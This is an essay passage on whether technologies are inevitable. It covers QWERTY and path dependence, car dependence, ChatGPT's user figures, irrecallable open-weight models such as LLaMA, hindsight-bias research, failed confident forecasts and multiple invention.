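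Firms do think this way. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of the computer company Sun Microsystems, says in Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas." (Java is a programming language.) But the owner of B must know that B will improve that much, and Puffert points out that people seldom know this about a new technology. Foresight makes a bad outcome less likely, but it doesn't make the result of the contest predictable from the start.

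### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous test case is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard layout, named after the first six letters of its top row. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) presents the layout's history as an example of path dependence.

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter in which metal bars swung up to strike the paper. The bars tended to jam when the typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. The machine cost $125 and sold badly, and David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines had other layouts. One had ten letters in its middle row that were enough to write over 70% of English words.

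David thought the decisive event was the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s. Its teachers adapted it to Remington's layout from the beginning. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Other makers adopted Remington's layout because they could change their keys more cheaply than typists could change their habits. The industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, when newer designs had already removed the original reason for it. David thought competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that it was the wrong one included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to these experiments, retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days.

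Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they again described the problems with a Navy study of the Dvorak keyboard. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, and their average speed rose 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists were given extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last test scores, while it compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. They also discovered that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies, and a later researcher reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment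 himself.

That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful trial for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of Dvorak training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speeds. Strong then continued their training and gave similar training to ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. In a 1973 study at the manufacturer Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. If the difference lasted, a typist would need about 4,000 hours of typing to make up the training time.

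This is good evidence that Dvorak's layout is not much better. But as Puffert notes, it doesn't address David's explanation of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis did show that people also touch-typed on other keyboards. In 1889, one typist reached 142 words a minute over five minutes on a rival machine, the Caligraph. They also argued that makers of other typewriters could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that the makers did so in the years that mattered. David showed that independent teachers were teaching QWERTY.

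Whether QWERTY was inevitable depends on whether another layout could have won in the 1890s. The quality of Dvorak's keyboard hardly matters to that question, since he patented it some forty years after QWERTY had won. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative", then several layouts were good enough, and merit alone does not explain why QWERTY took the market. They see its victory as the result of a fair contest, but an early accident can decide a contest between layouts of similar quality.

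There is a better argument that the layout was no accident. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) used Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, to estimate how often Sholes's machine would have risked jamming. It reports that with QWERTY there were 146 places where one letter followed another from the neighbouring bar, while with Dvorak's layout there would have been 2,358. So QWERTY suited the machine of 1873 extremely well. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) had also used text searches, but concluded that the evidence strongly supported David and Arthur. The later paper rejects their view that QWERTY was a historical accident. I don't think the new count settles this, because a good reason for choosing QWERTY in 1873 cannot by itself explain why people still use it on machines that have no bars to jam.

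### The private car

Arthur applied the same reasoning to cars. In the 1890s, steam engines, electric motors and petrol engines competed to power them. Arthur thinks petrol gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. He also mentions a 1970 NASA study, whose author concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. A design study is weak evidence about how steam cars would have performed after seventy years of development, and Arthur advises caution about engineering claims.

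Norway helped bring back the electric car by exempting it from the heavy taxes on buying other cars. In 2024, nearly nine in ten new cars sold there were fully electric. Arthur had predicted something like this in his discussion of road and rail. He thought small subsidies would not revive the side that had lost, but large ones would swing the whole market. Norway also needed better batteries, which came mostly from companies elsewhere. Still, petrol had dominated for about a century, and one government helped end its dominance of new sales there in roughly fifteen years.

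How much a society relies on cars is a separate question from what powers them. Singapore and the United States are both rich and could buy the same cars, but Singapore has about 11 cars for every 100 people, while the United States has around 80 cars and light trucks. Since 1990, anyone registering a new car in Singapore has had to buy a certificate at auction, and the government decides how many to sell. In the United States, the federal government paid 90% of the cost of building the interstate highways from 1956.

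Singapore is a compact city with a good rail network, so a large rural country could not simply copy its result. Even so, "rich countries will have cars" is a different claim from "rich countries will depend on cars", and government decisions about roads, taxes and trains greatly influenced how much rich countries depend on them. We have no comparable evidence on whether a rich country could do without cars altogether, because none has tried.

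### A billion weekly users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, mentions "our collective 1.2B weekly users", or about one person in seven worldwide. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figure as ChatGPT's alone, but OpenAI's word "collective" suggests that it covers all the company's products.

Chatbots are therefore possible, demonstrated, on sale and widely used. The number of weekly users doesn't show how much people would lose without them, because someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as a programmer who works with ChatGPT all day. IT之家 reports that ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office work and programming, have more than 35 million weekly users, about 3% of the total.

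Price matters as well. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers, so only about one user in eighteen was paying for a subscription. The rest have shown that they like ChatGPT when it is free, but these figures don't show how many of them would pay for it, or miss it badly if it disappeared.

The count is also a poor guide to whether OpenAI will last. OpenAI said in the same announcement that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. In Arthur's model, a lead like that would probably secure OpenAI's position, but only if each extra user kept making ChatGPT more attractive to the next one. This may be happening to some extent, since developers prefer to build for a product with many users. But a person asking a question gains little from a billion others doing the same, and trying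 a rival takes a minute. Switching gets harder once a chatbot holds years of someone's conversations and has access to their email. CTV News reported that OpenAI passed a billion active users later than it had expected, after facing stronger competition.

Some people who don't appear in these figures still cannot easily refuse AI. If an employer uses software to rank applications, an applicant can avoid it only by not applying. This loss of choice comes from the employer's decision, and a law could change it.

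Giving up AI would now be difficult for a whole society, especially for companies that have reorganised their work around it. But it would be easier than giving up fertiliser, because most people who did office work or programming before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 still know how to do it without a chatbot. This will become less true the longer they go without practising, and as younger workers arrive who never learned.

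### Models that nobody can recall

Part of AI is already irreversible because some developers have published open-weight models, whose trained parameters are files that anyone can download. A person with a copy can run it on their own computer or a rented one, modify it and pass it on without further contact with the developer.

By contrast, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users complained, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. It could do both because users never had their own copies of the model.

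Meta lost this kind of control in 2023. In February it began sharing the parameters of a model called LLaMA with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this didn't remove the copies people already had.

Publishing an AI model is irreversible in the fairly narrow sense that copies of it will exist that nobody can recall. People still need chips and electricity to run it, and the largest models need far more of both than a household has. Most users also abandon an old model when a better one appears. A government could make a published model harder to find and punish people for using it, but it could never be sure that every copy was gone. The developer also couldn't correct a dangerous fault in copies that other people hold.

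LLaMA's release was not inevitable. In January 2023, Meta could still have kept the model on its own servers and let researchers use it there. The existence of copies of LLaMA in 2033 was avoidable then, but it is very close to inevitable now. A developer that has not yet published a model can still keep it private, unless somebody steals it first.

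## Why successful technologies look inevitable afterwards

Somebody who reads in 2033 about how Meta lost control of LLaMA may think it had to happen. Successful technologies often look inevitable afterwards, for two reasons. One is hindsight bias: people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. The other is selection. Histories of technology are mostly about technologies that succeeded, so even a reader without hindsight bias would overestimate how often confident forecasts come true.

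### The war with the Gurkhas

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. In the first experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, reprinted 2003), students read a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in their own mountains, where British commanders used to the plains had trouble finding them.

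One group of 20 students read the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four more groups of 20 read the same passage with an extra sentence at the end saying that one of the outcomes had happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them. These groups then estimated the same four probabilities based on the passage. The table compares the average estimates.

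| Outcome | Students who did not know what happened | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, the students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

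He called the effect "creeping determinism", to distinguish it from philosophical determinism, which people believe in consciously. Students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who had not, but only about 2% of them gave it a probability of 100%, meaning they thought it had been inevitable.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.8 out of 7 on average, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

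In a second experiment, Fischhoff told new students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. The effect was weak for the Gurkha war, however. Students who had read that the British won gave this a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who did not know, and Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error. In a third experiment, students who knew an outcome guessed the answers of students who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

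Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied predictions that people had actually made. Just before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had.

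### "It had to happen"

Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, argue that researchers had been treating three different effects as one. People may misremember what they predicted, think they could have foreseen the outcome, or think the outcome was necessary. In their studies of political elections, the first two effects were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes went in opposite directions. Misremembering was similarly separate from the impression of necessity.

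The impression of necessity matters most for claims about technology, because a historian who never made a prediction about telephones has no prediction to misremember but may still believe that telephones had to come. Researchers measure this impression by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "Under the given circumstances, no different outcome was possible", which is close to saying that the outcome was inevitable given the circumstances.

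The better the story that leads up to an outcome, the more inevitable the outcome seems, according to *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012). They describe an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that people thinking about the future can see that many causes might lead to many results, but when they look back, they start from the one result that happened and trace it to a few causes. The story of the QWERTY keyboard is easy to tell this way, from jamming typebars to touch-typing teachers to today's keyboards. Each step makes sense, so the reader may not ask whether the teachers could have chosen another layout.

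A surprising outcome can also come to look inevitable if people find a good explanation for it. Roese and Vohs found that the most reliable way to reduce this hindsight bias is to explain how something else could have happened. In one study, doctors who gave a reason for each of several possible diagnoses had less hindsight bias about the correct one than doctors who did not, although they still had some. Two or three alternatives are enough. People who try to think of ten find it hard and conclude that the alternatives must have been implausible.

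### How large the bias is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. With an effect of this size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who do not. A 1991 meta-analysis described the effect as small, but its correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35, which is fairly close to the 2004 result.

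Guilbault and colleagues found a larger hindsight bias for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events or case histories. They also found that attempts to reduce the bias had not made it smaller on average, though some methods may work better than others.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of d = 0.60, and two failures. One failure is *Hindsight Bias* (2025), in which Seda and colleagues studied 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. The effect was only d = 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT describes the other failure, from 2024, in almost the same words, so the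 two may be a single study.

Hartmut Blank, who proposed the division into three effects, has since become more doubtful about how general hindsight bias is. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study in which Blank and other psychologists surveyed 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies, meaning they had recorded their questions and analysis plan before seeing the results. If hindsight bias were strong, those who had not preregistered should have been more likely to find their results unsurprising, but the correlation was almost exactly zero. Blank and colleagues concluded that the generality of the bias "has been overestimated".

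The average effect of hindsight bias across many studies is hard to dismiss, but moderate. It may make a 35% chance seem like a 50% chance, so it is unlikely to be the only reason people call a technology inevitable.

### Was the invention obvious?

Patent law has the same problem. US law allows a patent only if the invention would not have been obvious beforehand to somebody with ordinary skill in the field, but the judge or juror who decides this has already seen the invention. In 1897 a federal appeals court upheld a patent on an improvement to the sewing machine, though it admitted that the improvement now seemed very simple. The Singer company had employed many skilled mechanics for years without any of them thinking of it, and then used it in more than nine million machines.

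The law professor Gregory Mandel tested the effect on mock jurors in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), using two real patents that had led to lawsuits. One was for a baseball with finger positions marked on it to teach pitching without a coach. The other was for a plastic fishing lure with salt mixed in to make it taste salty. Some participants read about the problem and the existing technology, then said whether a solution would have been obvious. Others read the same description and also learned what the inventor had done.

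| Invention | Called the solution obvious without knowing it | Called the solution obvious after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked baseball | 24% | 76% |
| Salty fishing lure | 23% | 59% |

*Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (271 Patent Blog, 2006) reports Mandel's finding that hindsight bias was larger in judgments of whether an invention was obvious than researchers had reported for other legal judgments. Instructions that warned jurors about hindsight, based on ones that courts use, did not reduce it. Participants who knew the invention and called it obvious were also more confident than those who had judged without knowing it.

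Lunney and Johnson (2012) report the percentages in *Not So Obvious After All* but dispute what they mean. They point out that Mandel asked the first group whether *a* solution was obvious and the second whether *this* solution was. The difference in wording probably did not create the gap. Anyone who finds the marked baseball obvious should also agree that a solution was obvious, so a consistent person would say yes to the first question at least as often as to the second. A person who says no to the first question has probably failed to think of the baseball, which is the failure Mandel wanted to measure.

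Their second objection is stronger. Mandel gave people about a page on a subject they knew little about, so they may have thought the problem harder than a skilled person would have, and learning the solution would then have corrected their mistake. Lunney and Johnson note that the judges who heard each of the two cases were evenly divided on obviousness, so 76% and 59% look no less reasonable than 24% and 23%. They admit that court decisions are a poor guide to the right answer, since the judges were applying rules that already assumed hindsight was a danger.

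Lunney and Johnson also ran their own version of the experiment with a problem about toothbrushes. Among students who didn't know the solution, 48% thought one would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who knew it. A third group knew that somebody had solved the problem and saw four possible designs, but didn't know which was the real one. Only 38% of this group called the real design obvious. A fourth group did the same after trying to solve the problem themselves, and 58% called it obvious. Lunney and Johnson took this as evidence that working on a problem makes people judge it more like experts do, and that hindsight has a similar effect.

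This is weak support for their view because the last two groups had 50 people each, so the difference between them could well be due to chance. We would also expect the 38% result if hindsight bias were real, since hindsight can have little effect on people who do not know which design succeeded.

Mandel's experiments are the closest test on technology, but an obvious invention is not quite the same as an inevitable one. A solution that one competent engineer would probably miss may still be almost certain to appear if ten thousand are looking for it, and an obvious solution may never appear if nobody wants it enough to build it.

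### A perfect record among the winners

Fischhoff quotes the economic historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians give "an appearance of inevitability" to the existing order by emphasising the forces that won and playing down those that lost. An order described this way can look inevitable even to a reader who makes no error of judgement.

Suppose forecasters call 100 technologies inevitable, and 30 of them succeed. Fifty years later, a writer lists the technologies that everybody uses, looks up early predictions about them, and finds those 30 forecasts. The writer reports each one accurately, and all 30 were right, but only 30% of the original forecasts came true. The other 70 were about technologies that hardly anybody now uses or remembers, so the writer never looked them up.

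The writer would also need to know how often technologies succeeded when nobody had called them inevitable. If only 10% of those succeeded, the forecasters had some skill, because the technologies they did call inevitable succeeded three times as often, though most of them still failed.

Altman's list of past inventions "and soon AGI" contains only technologies that succeeded, apart from the one he is predicting. A similar list in 1965 could have included the steamship, the railway, the jet airliner and soon the supersonic airliner, which never became common. The printing press and the car, which Eisikovits mentions as subjects of earlier claims of this kind, also succeeded. Lists of inventions that several people made independently are selective too, because they cannot include anything that nobody made.

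### Four confident forecasts

The supersonic airliner is a good example of what such lists leave out. On 5 June 1963 President Kennedy told graduates of the US Air Force Academy that neither the economics nor the politics of international air competition "permits us to stand still", and committed the government to helping industry build a supersonic airliner. The US aviation authority later forecast a market for about 500 by 1990. Boeing's engineers designed the 747 so that it could carry freight, because they expected supersonic aircraft to take its passengers. Congress stopped paying for the American project in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype, and Europe's Concorde sold in tiny numbers. Noise and the laws against it were part of the reason.

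The American telephone company AT&T was just as confident about the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and a camera. Julius Molnar, an executive at its research laboratory, wrote in 1969 that it was an opportunity "of equal magnitude" to the one Alexander Graham Bell had seen in the telephone. AT&T began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970. Its executives talked of a million sets by 1980, but customers never had more than about 500.

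More recently, companies made similar predictions about the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets and other devices. Facebook changed its name to Meta on 28 October 2021. In a letter that day, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the metaverse "the next chapter for the internet" and hoped it would reach a billion people within a decade. In February 2022, the research firm Gartner predicted that a quarter of people, or about two billion, would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026.

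Nothing on that scale exists. Roblox, an online platform of user-made games that most people play without a headset, had only about 150 million daily users in late 2025. Meta's division for headsets and virtual worlds had operating losses of almost $58 billion from 2021 to 2024. Zuckerberg's prediction of a billion users could still come true in the five years it has left, but Gartner's deadline is this month.

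Forecasts about AI have failed in the same way. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 they were still far from that. But AI now does a good deal of the intellectual work Simon had in mind, just as people now make video calls every day.

Simon and Molnar were wrong about the date, and AT&T about the product. But people can describe any failed forecast as merely early if they ignore its deadline.

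These four cases do not show how often confident forecasts fail, because they were chosen from the failures. A fair test needs a list of forecasts written down in advance. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had experts check the list for a 2002 study and reported that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Fewer than half is much worse than "very likely" suggests, though the result for computing is somewhat encouraging for people who make confident forecasts about AI. One list by two people cannot settle how far to trust computing forecasts in general.

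### What one success is worth as evidence

Some of what looks like hindsight bias may be sensible learning from outcomes. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who knows about four wars just like the one in his passage, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing that they won a fifth, this person should think a Gurkha victory more likely than the original 50%. Similarly, a technology's success is some evidence that its chances were good.

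We can work out how much evidence a single success provides in a simple case. Suppose somebody has no idea what a technology's chance of success is, so every value from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. Their estimate of its chance is the average of these values, 1/2. If the technology then succeeds, 80% becomes four times as believable as 20%, because success is four times as likely with an 80% chance as with a 20% chance. In general, the weight on each possible chance p changes from 1 to 2p, where the 2 makes the weights add up to one. The new average is the integral of 2p × p from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The Pólya urn gives the same answer, since two of its three balls are red after one red draw.

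One success therefore raises the estimate of the technology's chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3. It raises the probability that success was almost certain all along, with a chance above 95%, only from 5% to just under 10%.

Treating all possible chances of success as equally likely gives no weight to a chance of exactly 100%, so it rules out inevitability from the start. Suppose instead that someone begins with a 10% probability that the technology was bound to succeed, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all the possible chances. Success is certain in the first case and has an even chance overall in the second. After the technology succeeds, the probability that it was inevitable is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%.

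Nobody can rerun the history of the telephone to see whether it comes out the same way, so we have to estimate the chance of success from other technologies, and the estimate depends heavily on which ones we include. If every probability of success seemed equally likely at first, and s out of n similar technologies have succeeded, the estimate for the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If 30 out of 100 technologies succeeded, a writer who found only those 30 would calculate 31/32, or 97%, instead of 31/102, or 30%.

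In his first experiment, Fischhoff calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. Going from 1/2 to 2/3, as in the sums above, also doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1. The size of the students' shift therefore does not prove that they reasoned badly, and Fischhoff accepted that some of it could be learning. His later experiments are better evidence of a mistake, because in them he asked what people would have thought, or did think, without knowing the outcome. Learning that the British won is no reason to raise an estimate of how likely other students thought a British win was before they knew the result.

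Hindsight bias and learning may come from the same process. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a follow-up to a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, explains that the earlier study found hindsight bias when people learned facts about some objects and then tried to recall their old estimates of others of the same kind. The same people also got better at estimating new objects, so they had learned something useful even as their memory of what they had thought before became less accurate.

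Roese and Vohs argue that whether people should use their knowledge of an outcome depends on what they use it for. A doctor who sees a tumour on a new X-ray should use that knowledge to plan the patient's treatment, but it would be unfair to use it to blame another doctor for missing the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looked normal. Similarly, somebody deciding in 2026 whether to expect more from AI can reasonably count ChatGPT's success as evidence in favour. But that success is only a small part of the evidence on whether it was already inevitable in 2015, which depends on what could still have gone differently then.

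## The same invention made twice: evidence that inventions do not depend on one inventor

Elisha Gray had an almost identical design for the telephone on the day in 1876 when Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for the patent, so if Bell had died young, Americans would probably still have had telephones within a few years. Historians have collected hundreds of cases of multiple invention, in which two or more people independently make the same invention. These cases are the strongest historical evidence that technologies arrive when the conditions are right and do not depend on a particular inventor.

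Few people dispute that an invention two people made independently would have existed without one of them. People disagree about how many inventions, like the telephone, were made independently more than once, and about how much we can conclude from those cases, since removing one inventor from history is a much smaller change than removing everyone who might have done the work.

### From a list of 148 to a general rule

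In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Most of the entries are scientific discoveries, with only 13 listed under mechanical inventions such as the sewing machine and 18 under electricity.

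Some entries are much better evidence than others. The astronomers saw sunspots within about three years of the telescope's appearance, which suggests that almost anyone who pointed one at the Sun would have found them. But the list also pairs Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with that of three botanists in 1900, and it names both Gutenberg and Laurens Coster of Haarlem as inventors of printing, though most historians now regard Coster's claim as a legend. Ogburn and Thomas marked some doubtful names with question marks and warned that one person's version was sometimes much more complete than another's.

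A list of inventions that only one person made would prove little, because once people have heard of an invention, they have no reason to invent it again.

Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, argued in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples," meaning discoveries that more than one person makes independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, on a University of Turku blog, quotes his claim that discoveries made only once are "the residual cases." His example was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

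Merton's rule is hard to test. If two people make a discovery independently, that supports the rule, but if only one person makes it, a defender can say that the announcement stopped everyone else. Cases like Cavendish's avoid this problem because there was no announcement to stop others, but few scientists leave such good notebooks and so many unpublished results.

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, quote Merton's rule to support their claim that the future of technology is already fixed. Merton was more careful. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. But he thought this held only under conditions that nobody had yet properly identified. Historians know who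 solved a problem, but they usually don't know how many other people tried and failed. If funders supported only one or two researchers, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

Suppose each researcher who works on a problem has a 10% chance of solving it within ten years, regardless of what the others do. The chance that someone solves it in that time is 41% with five researchers, 88% with twenty, and more than 99% with fifty. Merton was arguing against officials who thought that paying several teams to do the same research wasted money.

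He also thought that other people would eventually have made the discoveries of geniuses, but that it would have taken many of them to replace one genius. On this view, losing a great scientist delays discoveries but doesn't prevent them. Einstein may be an example. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, thought somebody else would have found relativity, but not for at least ten years.

### Kelly's light bulbs

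Kevin Kelly's remark that telephones were inevitable and the iPhone was not rests on an argument in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010). The chapter cites historians who list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Their bulbs had different filaments, voltages and shapes. Kelly concludes that some kind of incandescent bulb was inevitable, but that a coil of tungsten inside an oval vacuum bulb was not. He says the same of the microphone, the laser and the transistor.

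The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that perhaps ten thousand people think of a possible invention, and fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to make it. He estimated that nine out of ten drop out at each further stage, from working out the details to building a reliable device to getting the world to adopt it. These numbers are guesses, but odds like these would explain how an invention can look both inevitable and improbable. Somebody was very likely to succeed with the light bulb, even though Edison in particular was not.

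Kelly's best example is the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Six teams discovered it independently during the Second World War, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. Wartime secrecy kept them apart, so we can be more confident than usual that they did not copy one another. But they had a common starting point, because German chemists had published the discovery of nuclear fission before the war. Kelly notes that the six teams wrote the formula differently and that four of them treated it only as theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of them went on to build the bomb.

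Kelly also relies on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with others to get 1,546 cases. Simonton counted how many discoveries two people had made, how many three had made, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent events produce. Kelly takes this as evidence that inventors are close to interchangeable.

A Poisson distribution predicts how many possible discoveries nobody makes. If people make each possible discovery m times on average, the share that nobody makes is e^(−m), the share that exactly one person makes is m × e^(−m), and the rest are multiples, made by two or more people.

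| Average number of times people make each possible discovery | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more people make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries that people did make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

In the third row, more than four in ten of the recorded discoveries are multiples, yet people have missed more than a third of the discoveries they could have made. For simplicity, the table assumes that every discovery is equally easy and that nobody stops work on hearing that somebody else has finished. Because people do stop, the true average is higher than we would estimate from the recorded multiples. Somebody may also make the missed discoveries later. Even so, a high rate of multiple discovery doesn't prove that people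 find nearly everything they could find.

### The order of prehistoric inventions

Kelly's other evidence comes from societies that had little or no contact with one another. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the regions acquired them. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, they got 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 when they added the Americas.

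Much of this agreement is unsurprising, because some inventions require earlier ones, as cloth requires thread. Kelly thinks that some of the order has no such explanation. He says that metalwork always follows pottery although it doesn't have to, but people around the Great Lakes of North America hammered copper into tools thousands of years before anybody there made pots. Troeng's catalogue also lists only inventions that three regions had in common, so it doesn't show how often their inventions differed. Only 22 of the 53 appeared independently in the Americas too.

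Like the tree of dependencies in the Mechanize essay, a shared order of inventions shows what has to come first, but it doesn't show that a society with copper will go on to make iron.

### The examples in the Mechanize essay

Barnett and colleagues argue from history that technologies usually appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once, and that isolated societies end up with the same basic technologies.

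Aluminium is a strong example. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, without knowing about each other, both found that they could extract the metal by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through it. The timing was probably not a coincidence, since the process needs a great deal of electricity and practical generators had become available only in the previous twenty years.

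The jet engine is also a good case, though it is a little less certain that its two inventors worked independently. The German engineer Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. Whittle's patent had been public for several years, but historians generally accept that von Ohain started work without knowing about it.

The claim about speed is harder to assess. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But GPT-4 also needed more than computing power, and some inventions took much longer to follow their prerequisites. Italians were wearing spectacles by the end of the thirteenth century, but the first telescopes date from 1608. Einstein described the effect behind the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser,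 in 1917, and Charles Townes and his colleagues built the first maser in the 1950s.

A defender can reply that the telescope was not yet possible because medieval lenses were too poor, which may be true. But if we decide that a technology became possible only shortly before somebody invented it, every invention will seem to have come quickly. To test the claim, we would have to date the prerequisites without looking at when the invention appeared.

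Barnett and colleagues compare two societies that had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, the Spanish and the Aztecs, whom Hernán Cortés reached in 1519. Both had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids, cotton cloth, currency, the concept of zero, monumental stone buildings, monarchs, nobles, tax officials and standing armies. However, the Spanish did not develop all of this themselves. They learned to use zero from Arabic mathematicians, who had learned it from Indian ones.

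There were also large differences. The Aztecs had no iron tools or ocean-going ships. They did not use wheels for transport, although people in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals. Barnett and colleagues allow for local variation, and they would presumably point out that the Aztecs had no horses or oxen to pull a cart. But they leave these differences out of the comparison. If we treat every similarity as evidence of a fixed path and every difference as a result of local conditions, no comparison could count against the theory.

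A reply to the essay on the Cosmos Institute blog also objects that simultaneous invention doesn't show there was only one way to solve a problem. Many clever people can see that one technology makes another possible, so it is no surprise when several of them invent it at once. Hall and Héroult did find the same method, but the light-bulb makers before Edison found more than twenty versions.

### How often it happens

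Lists of examples can't show how often inventions are made more than once, because nobody knows how many inventions their compilers looked at. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to fix this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took the inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, about 190 in all, and looked for other people who had worked on each one.

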